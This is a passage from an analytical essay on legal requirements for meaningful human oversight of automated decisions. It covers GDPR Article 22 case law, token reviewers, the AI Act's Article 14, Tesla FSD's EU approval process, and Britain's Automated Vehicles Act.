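If a human reviews the case before the decision, Article 22 might not apply. A human can also review the decision afterwards, at the applicant's request. Article 22 gives the applicant a right to be heard only by this later reviewer.

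### Why a token reviewer is attractive

Suppose a home insurer refuses 3,000 online applications a month by computer alone and relies on the contract exception. If 5% of those applicants ask for a human review and each review takes 30 minutes, the insurer needs 75 hours of staff time a month. It could instead pay someone to click through all 3,000 refusals at 20 seconds each, which would take under 17 hours.

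If the clicking took the refusals outside Article 22, the insurer would save about 58 hours a month. The 150 people who would each have had half an hour of a person's attention would lose their right to it. All 3,000 would lose the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR guarantees for Article 22 decisions. They would keep more general rights, such as the right to see their data and have mistakes in it corrected.

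Some newer EU laws remove much of this incentive by dropping the word "solely". Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever the credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. The 2024 Platform Work Directive entitles gig workers to an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported. A company gains nothing under these provisions by adding a token reviewer. But the Platform Work Directive also requires a human to make any decision to terminate a worker's account, which could still encourage companies to use a token reviewer.

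### What regulators and courts expect of the reviewer

In guidelines finalised in February 2018, EU data-protection regulators wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as meaningful oversight.

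The guidelines do not bind courts, and they do not specify how much influence a reviewer must have. A reviewer who changes one decision in a thousand has some influence, but it is hard to call the other 999 decisions human on that basis.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the scoring that precedes a human decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, assessed her negatively. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. The agency described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

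The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would leave a gap in protection, because the duty to explain would fall only on the bank, which would not have the information the agency holds. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke it individually.

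Laux and Ruschemeier take the ruling to mean that a decision can be automated even if the person responsible has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that complying with the AI Act's oversight duties does not remove a decision from the scope of Article 22. The EU's data-protection authorities had earlier suggested that qualified human oversight could secure respect for Article 22. Both positions can be right, since oversight may help an organisation comply with the article without guaranteeing that it does.

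The Court did not define "draws strongly", and the rate at which a reviewer agrees with a score is not enough to show whether the reviewer relied on it. Careful reviewers agree more often with more accurate systems, so their independence becomes harder to show as accuracy improves. Suppose a score is correct for 97% of applicants and a loan officer judges every case perfectly from the payslips. The officer will agree with the score 97% of the time, and a judge who saw only that figure might conclude that the officer was deferring to the score.

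In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

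The Court tied this right to the ability to contest a decision, because someone who does not know the reasons for a decision can hardly challenge it. But the Court took as given that the assessment was an automated decision, so a company can still argue in a later case that a human was involved and that the right to this explanation does not arise.

Uber made that kind of argument in Amsterdam after deactivating several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, saying that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result, finding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

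In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the appeal court treated fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions and ordered the company to explain them. These rulings show that a court does not have to accept a company's description of its own process. They do not establish how much review would have been enough, and a company with better records of what its reviewers did might win on similar facts.

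The outcome of the Uber case depended on proof. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision, so whoever has to supply the proof will often lose. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) illustrates the danger of such reliance with a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

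The EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it operated alone and to apply effective oversight accordingly, though it offers this as practical advice, not legal interpretation. Courts could reasonably go further and require the organisation to prove that human involvement was meaningful, since the organisation controls the records.

### Newer definitions of human involvement

The United Kingdom and California have since written human involvement into their definitions of automated decision-making. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

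| Rule | What counts as human involvement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2018 | Meaningful oversight by someone with authority and competence who considers all the relevant data | How much influence the person must have |
| UK Act, 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement", taking account of how far profiling produced the decision | What "meaningful" means, though ministers can specify cases that do or do not qualify |
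| California rules, 2025 | A person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | How thorough the analysis must be |

The UK Act makes the word "meaningful" binding but barely explains it. It also relaxes the underlying rule by letting organisations automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. These safeguards apply only where meaningful involvement is absent, so a company still has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do.

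California's definition is the most useful to an auditor because it describes tasks. The hypothetical caseworker's records looked normal, but the caseworker missed most of the program's errors because the correct income was in a separate database that the caseworker rarely opened. That database was relevant information, so the review would probably fail both the Californian and the EU test, though an investigator would first have to learn that the database mattered.

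California's rules are narrower in another respect. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, including where its output was a key factor. If a bank officer analyses a file properly but gives great weight to a score, the final rules would not cover the score, but it might still count as an automated decision under *SCHUFA*.

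These tests demand more than a presence requirement, because the reviewer has to do something with the file, but they are not effectiveness requirements, because none of them measures how many errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer could read everything, understand the output, have full authority and still make the decisions worse.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package separate from the AI Act amendments that legislators have since adopted. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the existing exceptions. It would also have meant that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

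AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

Rewording "forbidden unless" as "allowed only where" would not change which decisions are permitted if the list of exceptions stays the same. It could still affect interpretation, since courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The change to necessity matters more, because an insurer whose staff could decide applications themselves may currently struggle to show that automation is necessary.

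There is a reasonable case for relaxing that test. An insurer that could lawfully automate would have less reason to pretend that a human had decided, and its customers would keep the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. But the insurer would still have to pay for those safeguards if it automated openly, so it would keep some incentive to add a token reviewer.

Member states resisted the rewording. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's later draft from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right with exceptions, and it keeps the clarification that the fact that a human could make a decision does not by itself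 rule out automating it.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. Negotiations between the governments and Parliament can start only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

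### Approving every case and intervening by exception

A caseworker who must approve each decision has a different job from a Level 2 driver, who steps in only when something goes wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by this difference. A role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. It is corrective if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them.

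A small design change can move someone from one role to the other. If a program refuses a claim only after a caseworker approves the refusal, the caseworker is a gate. If it refuses the claim unless the caseworker objects within an hour, the caseworker is a switch. These arrangements are adjacent steps on an influential scale of automation, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role has changed in kind.

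An approval step gives some protection against a person's absence that a driver's brake pedal does not. If the caseworker who approves claims goes home ill, the claims wait, but if a Level 2 driver stops paying attention, the car continues towards the truck. The approval step gives no protection against a caseworker who approves claims without reading them.

The approving caseworker also gets a prompt for every case, whereas a driver may have to notice a failure without any alert. But the caseworker gets the same prompt whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so it doesn't help identify the errors. Similarly, a driver whose car requested a takeover before every bend would soon stop treating the request as a warning.

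The findings on takeover time therefore apply little to an office where decisions wait for approval, but those on misplaced trust are more relevant. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had to rate every mammogram themselves, so being a necessary part of the process did not protect them from automation bias.

Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 naturally calls for a human to approve each decision before it takes effect, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for someone who is prepared and able to intervene. A good arrangement of the second kind may then protect people better than a caseworker who rubber-stamps everything. They are right about the wording, but the 2018 guidelines and the Uber ruling already require more than a click. The test in the guidelines is whether the human influences the decision, and a click may have no influence even when the decision can't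 be made without it.

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both run a process and oversee it, but warn that someone who must keep it running may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or software that shows when the reviewer's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

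Their own example of mixed roles is an autonomous car. A person might have to confirm each lane change, be able to override the car's choice of route, and have no time to intervene in emergency braking, only the option of adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Asking whether a system has "a human in the loop" is therefore too crude, since the answer can differ from one function to the next.

If a supervisor works like a Level 2 driver, most of the decisions she oversees would probably still fall under Article 22. For example, a program might decide 1,000 claims a day, and a supervisor might have 24 hours to stop any of them. If she opens 50 files and changes ten decisions, she leaves the other 950 files unopened.

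- The 950 decisions she never opened are based solely on automated processing.
- She determined the outcome of the ten she changed.
- The 40 she read and left alone are harder to classify. On Baum and Laux's account, her inaction made no causal difference to those outcomes, although it did certify them. Under the guidelines, they might qualify as human decisions if she considered all the relevant data and could have changed them.

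An organisation could thus oversee a system well enough to satisfy Article 14 and still owe nearly all of its claimants the safeguards in Article 22. This is sensible, because a supervisor who watches for anomalies has not considered each claimant's circumstances.

### Reasons for human review besides catching errors

Article 22's predecessor, a provision in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, was meant to do more than prevent errors. In its first proposal, in 1990, the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that mattered to them, and worried about institutions that judged individuals by their "data shadow". Those concerns would remain even if a computer's decisions were always right. In 1992 the Commission added that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility, a problem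 now called automation bias.

Being heard is one benefit of human review that does not depend on how often the reviewer catches errors. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students considered a procedure fairer when they could give their opinion before someone set their work target. Those who could speak only after the target was fixed, when their opinion could no longer change it, still rated the procedure as fairer than did those who could not speak at all.

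This finding gives some support to human review for its own sake, but it also shows how an organisation could exploit such review. A claimant may be more satisfied with a bad decision after a polite conversation with someone who has no power to change it. Nominal oversight usually does not offer even that conversation, because the reviewer clicks through refusals before the applicants know about them.

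To contest a decision, a person needs reasons for it, a way to answer them and someone with the authority to change the outcome. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A student therefore could not have contested a grade through the group's experts. Nominal human review before a decision can also make contestation harder if the organisation uses it to argue that Article 22 does not apply.

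Accountability is the purpose that nominal oversight appears to serve best, because a signature identifies someone who can be asked to explain the decision. But a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on a file can explain only that the computer recommended refusal. Blaming that reviewer would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and would let the managers who set the pace avoid explaining themselves. Accountability works better when the person who answers for a decision also controlled the conditions under which it was made, and that person may be a manager who never saw the file.

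The argument from dignity is that a process that treats people only as data points should not decide an important part of their lives. It is the hardest of these arguments to test, and not everyone will accept it, since some applicants would prefer an accurate program to a tired or prejudiced official. But anyone who does accept it has reason to object to token review, which treats the applicant the same way as full automation and hides this.

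The EDPS's definition of "meaningful" oversight largely excludes these purposes, because it requires involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A reviewer who listened carefully, explained a correct refusal and changed nothing might not meet the definition, even though the applicant may have benefited. A hit rate would not measure that benefit either. An organisation could check for it separately by recording whether the reviewer read what the applicant submitted, replied to it and had the power to reach a different result.

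The driving record is almost no use for judging the value of human review beyond catching errors. A reviewer in a benefits office who catches few errors may still help the claimants who speak to them. A driver who fails to brake does nothing else for a pedestrian in the car's path, who has no use for a hearing or a statement of reasons.

For these purposes, the insurer's 150 half-hour reviews are better than its 3,000 clicks. But review on request helps only applicants who ask for it. Many of the other 2,850 may accept the refusal, while others may not know that a computer made it, or may lack the time or confidence to object. If the computer wrongly refused them, nobody would find out unless the insurer also checked some unchallenged refusals.

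## How EU vehicle approval law applies oversight rules to driver assistance

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to a car with Level 2 driver assistance. In the EU, the rules on keeping drivers attentive come mainly from type approval, which certifies that a vehicle model meets legal requirements before it can be sold. These rules are much more specific than Article 14 and limit, in seconds, how long a driver may look away before the car must respond. In 2026, Tesla sought approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which did not fully comply with these rules.

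### Why Article 14 does not reach the car

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product-safety laws in two sections. High-risk AI in a Section A product, such as a medical device or a lift, must meet the Act's own requirements. Section B covers cars, aircraft, ships and trains, among other products. Under Article 2(2), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, only these provisions apply to high-risk AI in a Section B product:

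- Article 6(1), which determines whether the system is high-risk;
- Article 60a, new in 2026, on testing in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws and set transitional and review rules.

Article 14 is not among the provisions that apply, and neither is Article 9 on risk management or Article 26 on deployers. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, apply only once vehicle law has absorbed the high-risk requirements. If a driving feature is not high-risk, Article 14 does not cover it either. De Lemos Campos criticises Article 14 as though it bound the makers of autonomous vehicles, and does not mention the exemption. The criticism may still be fair as a point about human supervision, but Article 14 does not bind those makers.

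Private motorists would have no duties under Article 26 in any case, because they are not deployers. A taxi company whose staff drive with a Level 2 system fits the definition of a deployer. But if the system is high-risk under Section B, Article 26 does not require the company to give its drivers the necessary training and support, although employment law may require something similar.

Under Article 60a, member states may allow real-world tests to check whether these systems meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. A country could therefore let a carmaker test its driver assistance against Article 14 before any law requires the system to comply with it.

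### The indirect route through Articles 107 and 109

Articles 107 and 109 are meant to bring the high-risk requirements into vehicle law later. Article 107 amends Regulation 2018/858, the main type-approval law, and Article 109 amends Regulation 2019/2144, on vehicle safety. When the Commission adopts certain further acts under either regulation that concern AI systems that are safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account".

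This obligation is weak, because the Commission could consider Article 14, decide that existing rules on driver monitoring are enough, and add nothing. Article 109 concerns acts on automated and fully automated vehicles. A Level 2 car is neither, so Article 107 is more relevant.

No vehicle act appears to incorporate Article 14 yet. In July 2026, European Union legislators wrote that the laws in Section B would incorporate the requirements "in due course", but they gave no date for vehicles.

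Machinery has a firmer timetable. The same amendments moved it from Section A to Section B to avoid a possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through acts that apply by 2 August 2028, when Article 14 starts to apply to Section A products. These acts must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

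Legislators could have set a similar deadline for cars. But even the machinery list omits Article 26, so the AI Act will not require a factory that uses a high-risk AI robot to assign a competent overseer. Any such duty will have to come from workplace-safety law.

### Convenience features and the definition of a safety component

Articles 107 and 109 cover only safety components, so a carmaker could try to avoid them by calling its system a convenience. EU legislators revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The new text adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Legislators say this excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience.

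Carmakers often advertise Level 2 as a convenience. But the definition of "intended purpose" in Osborne Clarke's text includes promotional and sales materials, so a company that also advertises its system as safer than a human driver would struggle to argue that convenience was its only purpose.

The argument from convenience should usually fail anyway, because a system that steers a car into a barrier endangers people however it is marketed. A manufacturer might reply that the driver is there to catch such failures, so a malfunction is dangerous only if the driver fails too. Accepting that reply would let manufacturers use the driver's duty to supervise to escape the rules on supervision. The crash record is also strong evidence against the reply, since drivers often did not step in.

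### What the vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which are roughly Level 2, while Level 3 systems fall under Regulation 157. The EU applies Regulation 171 through its type-approval law. Two other EU rules, on driver distraction and drowsiness, apply to new cars whether or not they have a Level 2 system.

| Issue | Article 14 | Vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|
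| Looking away | No time limit | Regulation 171: a warning after five seconds. EU distraction rule: 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h |
| Hands off the wheel | No equivalent | Regulation 171: a warning after five seconds, unless the approval allows hands-free driving |
| Drowsiness | Not mentioned | A warning when the driver reaches level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale |
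| No response from the person | No default action | Regulation 171: stronger warnings, then a response that brings the car to a stop |
| Too much trust | The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias | Regulation 171: the maker must design against over-reliance and may not mislead customers about what the system can do |
| Performance after sale | Not covered in Article 14, though other articles require monitoring | Regulation 171: the maker monitors the system and reports to the approval authority |

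An inspector can check most of the vehicle rules with a test driver and a stopwatch, but to test whether a system is "effectively overseen", someone would first have to decide what to measure.

The time limits are also stricter than the ten seconds that IIHS allows in its US ratings, but a warning that meets them can still come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a driver at 110 kilometres an hour looks down just as a stationary truck comes into view. If the warning comes after 3.5 seconds, the car has travelled 107 metres, and an alert driver then needs about 113 metres to react and stop. For braking alone to prevent the crash, the truck has to be in view for at least 7.2 seconds, or 8.7 seconds if the warning comes after five. In nearly half of the Autopilot frontal collisions that NHTSA timed, the hazard was in view for less than five seconds, so neither warning would have come in time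 to stop the car.

The distraction rule mainly covers downward glances, such as at a phone in the driver's lap. It could miss a phone held up in front of the windscreen, like the object the driver was holding in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash. Like the American checks, these limits concern drivers' eyes and hands, not whether a driver notices that the car is making a mistake.

### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

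RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. If a driver keeps failing the check, the system warns them and eventually becomes temporarily unavailable.

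FSD could not get an ordinary approval. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that current law permits hands-free driving on motorways, but that elsewhere a system that steers must require the driver's hands on the wheel. FSD also adapts its speed to other traffic when it cannot determine the speed limit with confidence. Some existing rules are written for separate functions that handle separate tasks, which does not suit software that operates as a single system.

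RDW therefore used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which allows a new technology to depart from existing requirements if the applicant demonstrates that it is at least as safe. Ford had already obtained approval for BlueCruise under the same article, though only for motorways. RDW's approval is provisional and valid only in the Netherlands until the EU authorises it, but other member states may recognise it in the meantime.

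The evidence was extensive for a driver assistance system. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's programme included more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 test-track scenarios, and its documents addressed over 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the authority spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests, made over 1,000 test runs and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that, after a dispute over Tesla's safety claims reached the Dutch parliament in June, RDW denied that the company had given it misleading data.

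RDW compared test vehicles that had FSD with recent Teslas that did not. This is a reasonable way to judge the car and driver together, but the result depends heavily on who was driving. People in test vehicles may well supervise more carefully than an owner who has used the system every day for six months. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they did, because RDW withholds some details as commercially sensitive. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

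RDW has also softened its main claim. When it announced the approval, it said strict monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it was saying "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test. A system can pass that test without being safer than an ordinary car driven manually.

Since the approval, RDW has required monthly reports from Tesla instead of yearly ones. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". This is at most weak evidence that the system is safe, because Dutch roads average about five deaths per billion kilometres driven, or 0.12 per 24 million. A system several times more dangerous could easily have had no fatal crash by June. The record is better evidence about minor crashes, but only if they count as relevant incidents, a term that RDW does not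 define.

RDW says that the US and European versions of FSD are not comparable one-to-one. If so, neither US crash investigations nor Tesla's US mileage can settle whether the European version is safe. But the driver has the same job in both places, so the US findings on drivers' attention are harder to dismiss than those on the software.

### Objections from other countries

The objections concerned both the driver's ability to take over and the car's speed. Traficom examined the first more closely than any other authority whose reasoning is public. Its specialist Jukka Juhola called the driver's monitoring and intervention "the system's primary means of risk management". Tesla's manual warns that the car may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first put them back on it, and it may already be turning. Traficom added that some Teslas have an unusually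 shaped steering wheel that may be harder to grip, and it questioned how well the system could overtake on hilly, winding roads where its cameras cannot see far ahead.

Traficom viewed FSD positively overall. It found that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver and reacted faster in many situations. Traficom acknowledged that this speed makes supervision harder, because a driver who is slower than the system has to anticipate its mistakes. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

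The speed dispute was about a setting that let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. Tesla justified the setting by saying that the car sometimes misreads the limit and that driving more slowly than everyone else can disrupt traffic. Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed, according to Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software*. In September, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, also called on the Commission and member states to reject two of FSD's speed functions, in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

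Higher speeds leave a supervising driver less time to intervene. On a road with an 80-kilometre-an-hour limit, Tesla FSD's 50% speed margin allowed up to 120 kilometres an hour, at which an alert driver needs about 129 metres to stop. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved a maximum margin of 10% in November. That allows 88 kilometres an hour on the same road, which reduces the stopping distance to about 79 metres.

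The setting now also returns to zero each time the car starts. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the driver must hold the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour and that warnings about inattention come earlier. Tesla also renamed the system, and RDW announced that the display and manual now call it "Tesla Assisted Driving". The new name may reduce the false expectations that worried NHTSA about "Autopilot", though drivers who learned the old name will not forget it at once.

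These changes helped win Germany's support. Its transport minister backed rapid EU-wide approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the new name and the 10% limit were Germany's conditions. The article also reports that France and Croatia had raised doubts about speeding, and that Croatia later approved the system.

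### The vote in December

Jakobi counts 12 member states that have accepted the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. EU-wide authorisation needs the support of at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, a committee of national representatives. Germany, which has not recognised the approval at home, has about 19% of the population, so its position matters a lot.

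The committee's discussion was postponed to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and the agenda for that meeting lists a possible vote. Jakobi reports that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. Matta's *Tesla FSD* reports that the Commission was still asking for changes as of 4 December, while Elon Musk hoped for approval that month. If the committee rejects the system, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

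A vote in favour would affect other carmakers too. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that Article 40 of the same regulation would then require the Commission to start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outsiders no formal way to comment on what amounts to a major policy decision. Companies need some confidentiality, but there seems to be little reason to treat the evidence on drivers' attention as a trade secret.

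ETSC's *Briefing* describes UN talks in January 2026 on amendments that could speed up the arrival of "Level 2++" systems, which do most of the driving but still require the driver to supervise.

### Specific rules or a gap in the general law

The case for leaving cars to vehicle law is that its rules are concrete and an authority tests the product before sale. Article 14, which covers systems such as hiring tools, contains nothing as specific as a five-second limit, and most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance with it. Vehicle authorities can also demand changes, as they did with the speed setting, and RDW can require monthly reports.

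The argument against this arrangement is that it leaves the best-documented failure of human oversight outside the EU's general law on human oversight. A court interpreting "effectively overseen" will probably never have to apply the phrase to a driver who was supervising Autopilot when the car hit a truck. Lawyers can still cite the record of driver assistance by analogy, but regulators don't have to consider it.

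Article 9's rule that safer design comes before information and training also does not apply to cars. If it did, an authority could ask why a car allows hands-free driving on a winding road, not only whether the driver can grab the wheel in time. Traficom's account of FSD relies first on the driver for safety. Article 39 requires a new system to be as safe as the current requirements would make it, and those requirements already accept that drivers will supervise. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence shows this kind of assistance to be safer than the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires.

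Oversight after a crash is also weak. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) argues that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, which found the gap in BlueCruise's monitoring by reconstructing the Philadelphia crash. ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* asked RDW how reliably FSD detects a driver who is holding something. An independent crash investigator could answer that from real cases, whereas an approval authority would be reviewing a system it had approved.

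The specific rules probably protect drivers better than Article 14 would. A carmaker could satisfy much of Article 14's wording with a good manual and a brake pedal, but it cannot meet Regulation 171 without a system that monitors the driver. Article 9 would add more than Article 14 if applied to cars, because it would make the carmaker justify each risk it leaves to the driver. The Commission could include that principle when it proposes changes to Regulation 171. But countries negotiate that regulation at the UN, and Article 107 binds only the Commission, so the high-risk requirements might have little influence on the final text.

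## Laws that release the driver from watching and make the maker answerable

Lawmakers can also respond to poor supervision by no longer requiring it. In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise cars whose users need not watch the road, and makes a company answerable for how those cars drive. Its main provisions are not yet in force, but they show in detail how a law could work without requiring a human supervisor.

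### The self-driving test and the company behind the car

A car passes the Act's self-driving test if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 system therefore fails, however well it steers, as long as its safety depends on someone watching, and the carmaker cannot rescue it by arguing that an attentive driver would catch its mistakes.

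The government applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on dry motorways and fail in towns. It must judge safety by a published statement of principles, which must aim to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the safety of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone.

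Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company is generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test, and must have a good reputation and sound finances. If the car does something that would be an offence with a person in control, such as running a red light, it counts as a traffic infraction under the Act. The government can then suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the Act also allows fines and notices ordering the company to comply or offer redress. Separate inspectors will investigate what caused a crash without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States.

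### The user-in-charge and the transition demand

While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity can continue after the person takes over. If the car steers towards a cyclist and the person grabs the wheel a second before impact, they are still protected unless their own driving fell below a careful and competent standard. This directly addresses the problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

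Users keep the driver's other duties, such as having insurance and being fit to drive. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work where the government has not authorised it.

As under UN Regulation 157, the car can issue a transition demand, which gives the user a set period to take over. The government must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

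- anyone who could legally be the user can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over;
- the car continues to drive itself safely and legally during that period;
- a further alert marks the end of the period;
- the car deals safely with a user who has not taken over.

The immunity ends when the period ends, even if the user has not touched the controls. After that, the user remains protected only if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover.

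The Act sets no number of seconds, whereas Regulation 157 requires at least ten.

### Why the Law Commissions rejected a duty to monitor

The Act grew out of work by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. The summary of their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), cites what respondents to their consultations called the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and once their eyes and minds leave the road they can do little about a sudden hazard. The commissions concluded that the law should not hold people accountable for failing to notice problems once they have been told they can stop paying attention.

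The full report, published by the Scottish Law Commission among others, distinguishes monitoring from "receptivity". A person can be receptive to a fire alarm, for example, without monitoring it. The commissions thought it fair to expect a user to respond to a clear, timely signal, but not to notice trouble without one.

The commissions applied this strictly. Under SAE's classification, a Level 3 user is expected to respond to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. They objected that even attentive drivers often handle a burst tyre badly, and that someone looking up from a film would probably do worse. They also rejected a French rule that requires users to give way to emergency vehicles, because a user may be deaf or playing loud music. A car that cannot handle these events must detect that and either issue a transition demand or stop safely.

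The commissions also wanted makers to gain a clear commercial advantage from building a car that is safe without human monitoring, so that users could do something else with their time.

Their scheme still relies partly on people. They recommended that users be barred from sleeping, so users must watch for their own drowsiness. They also decided not to require that a car always leave the traffic lane after a failed handover, partly because that requirement might delay self-driving cars for too long. They expected the car at least to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Stopping there can be dangerous on a motorway, so they wanted companies to disclose data on how likely users are to miss a demand to take over.

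### Marketing limits and progress by late 2026

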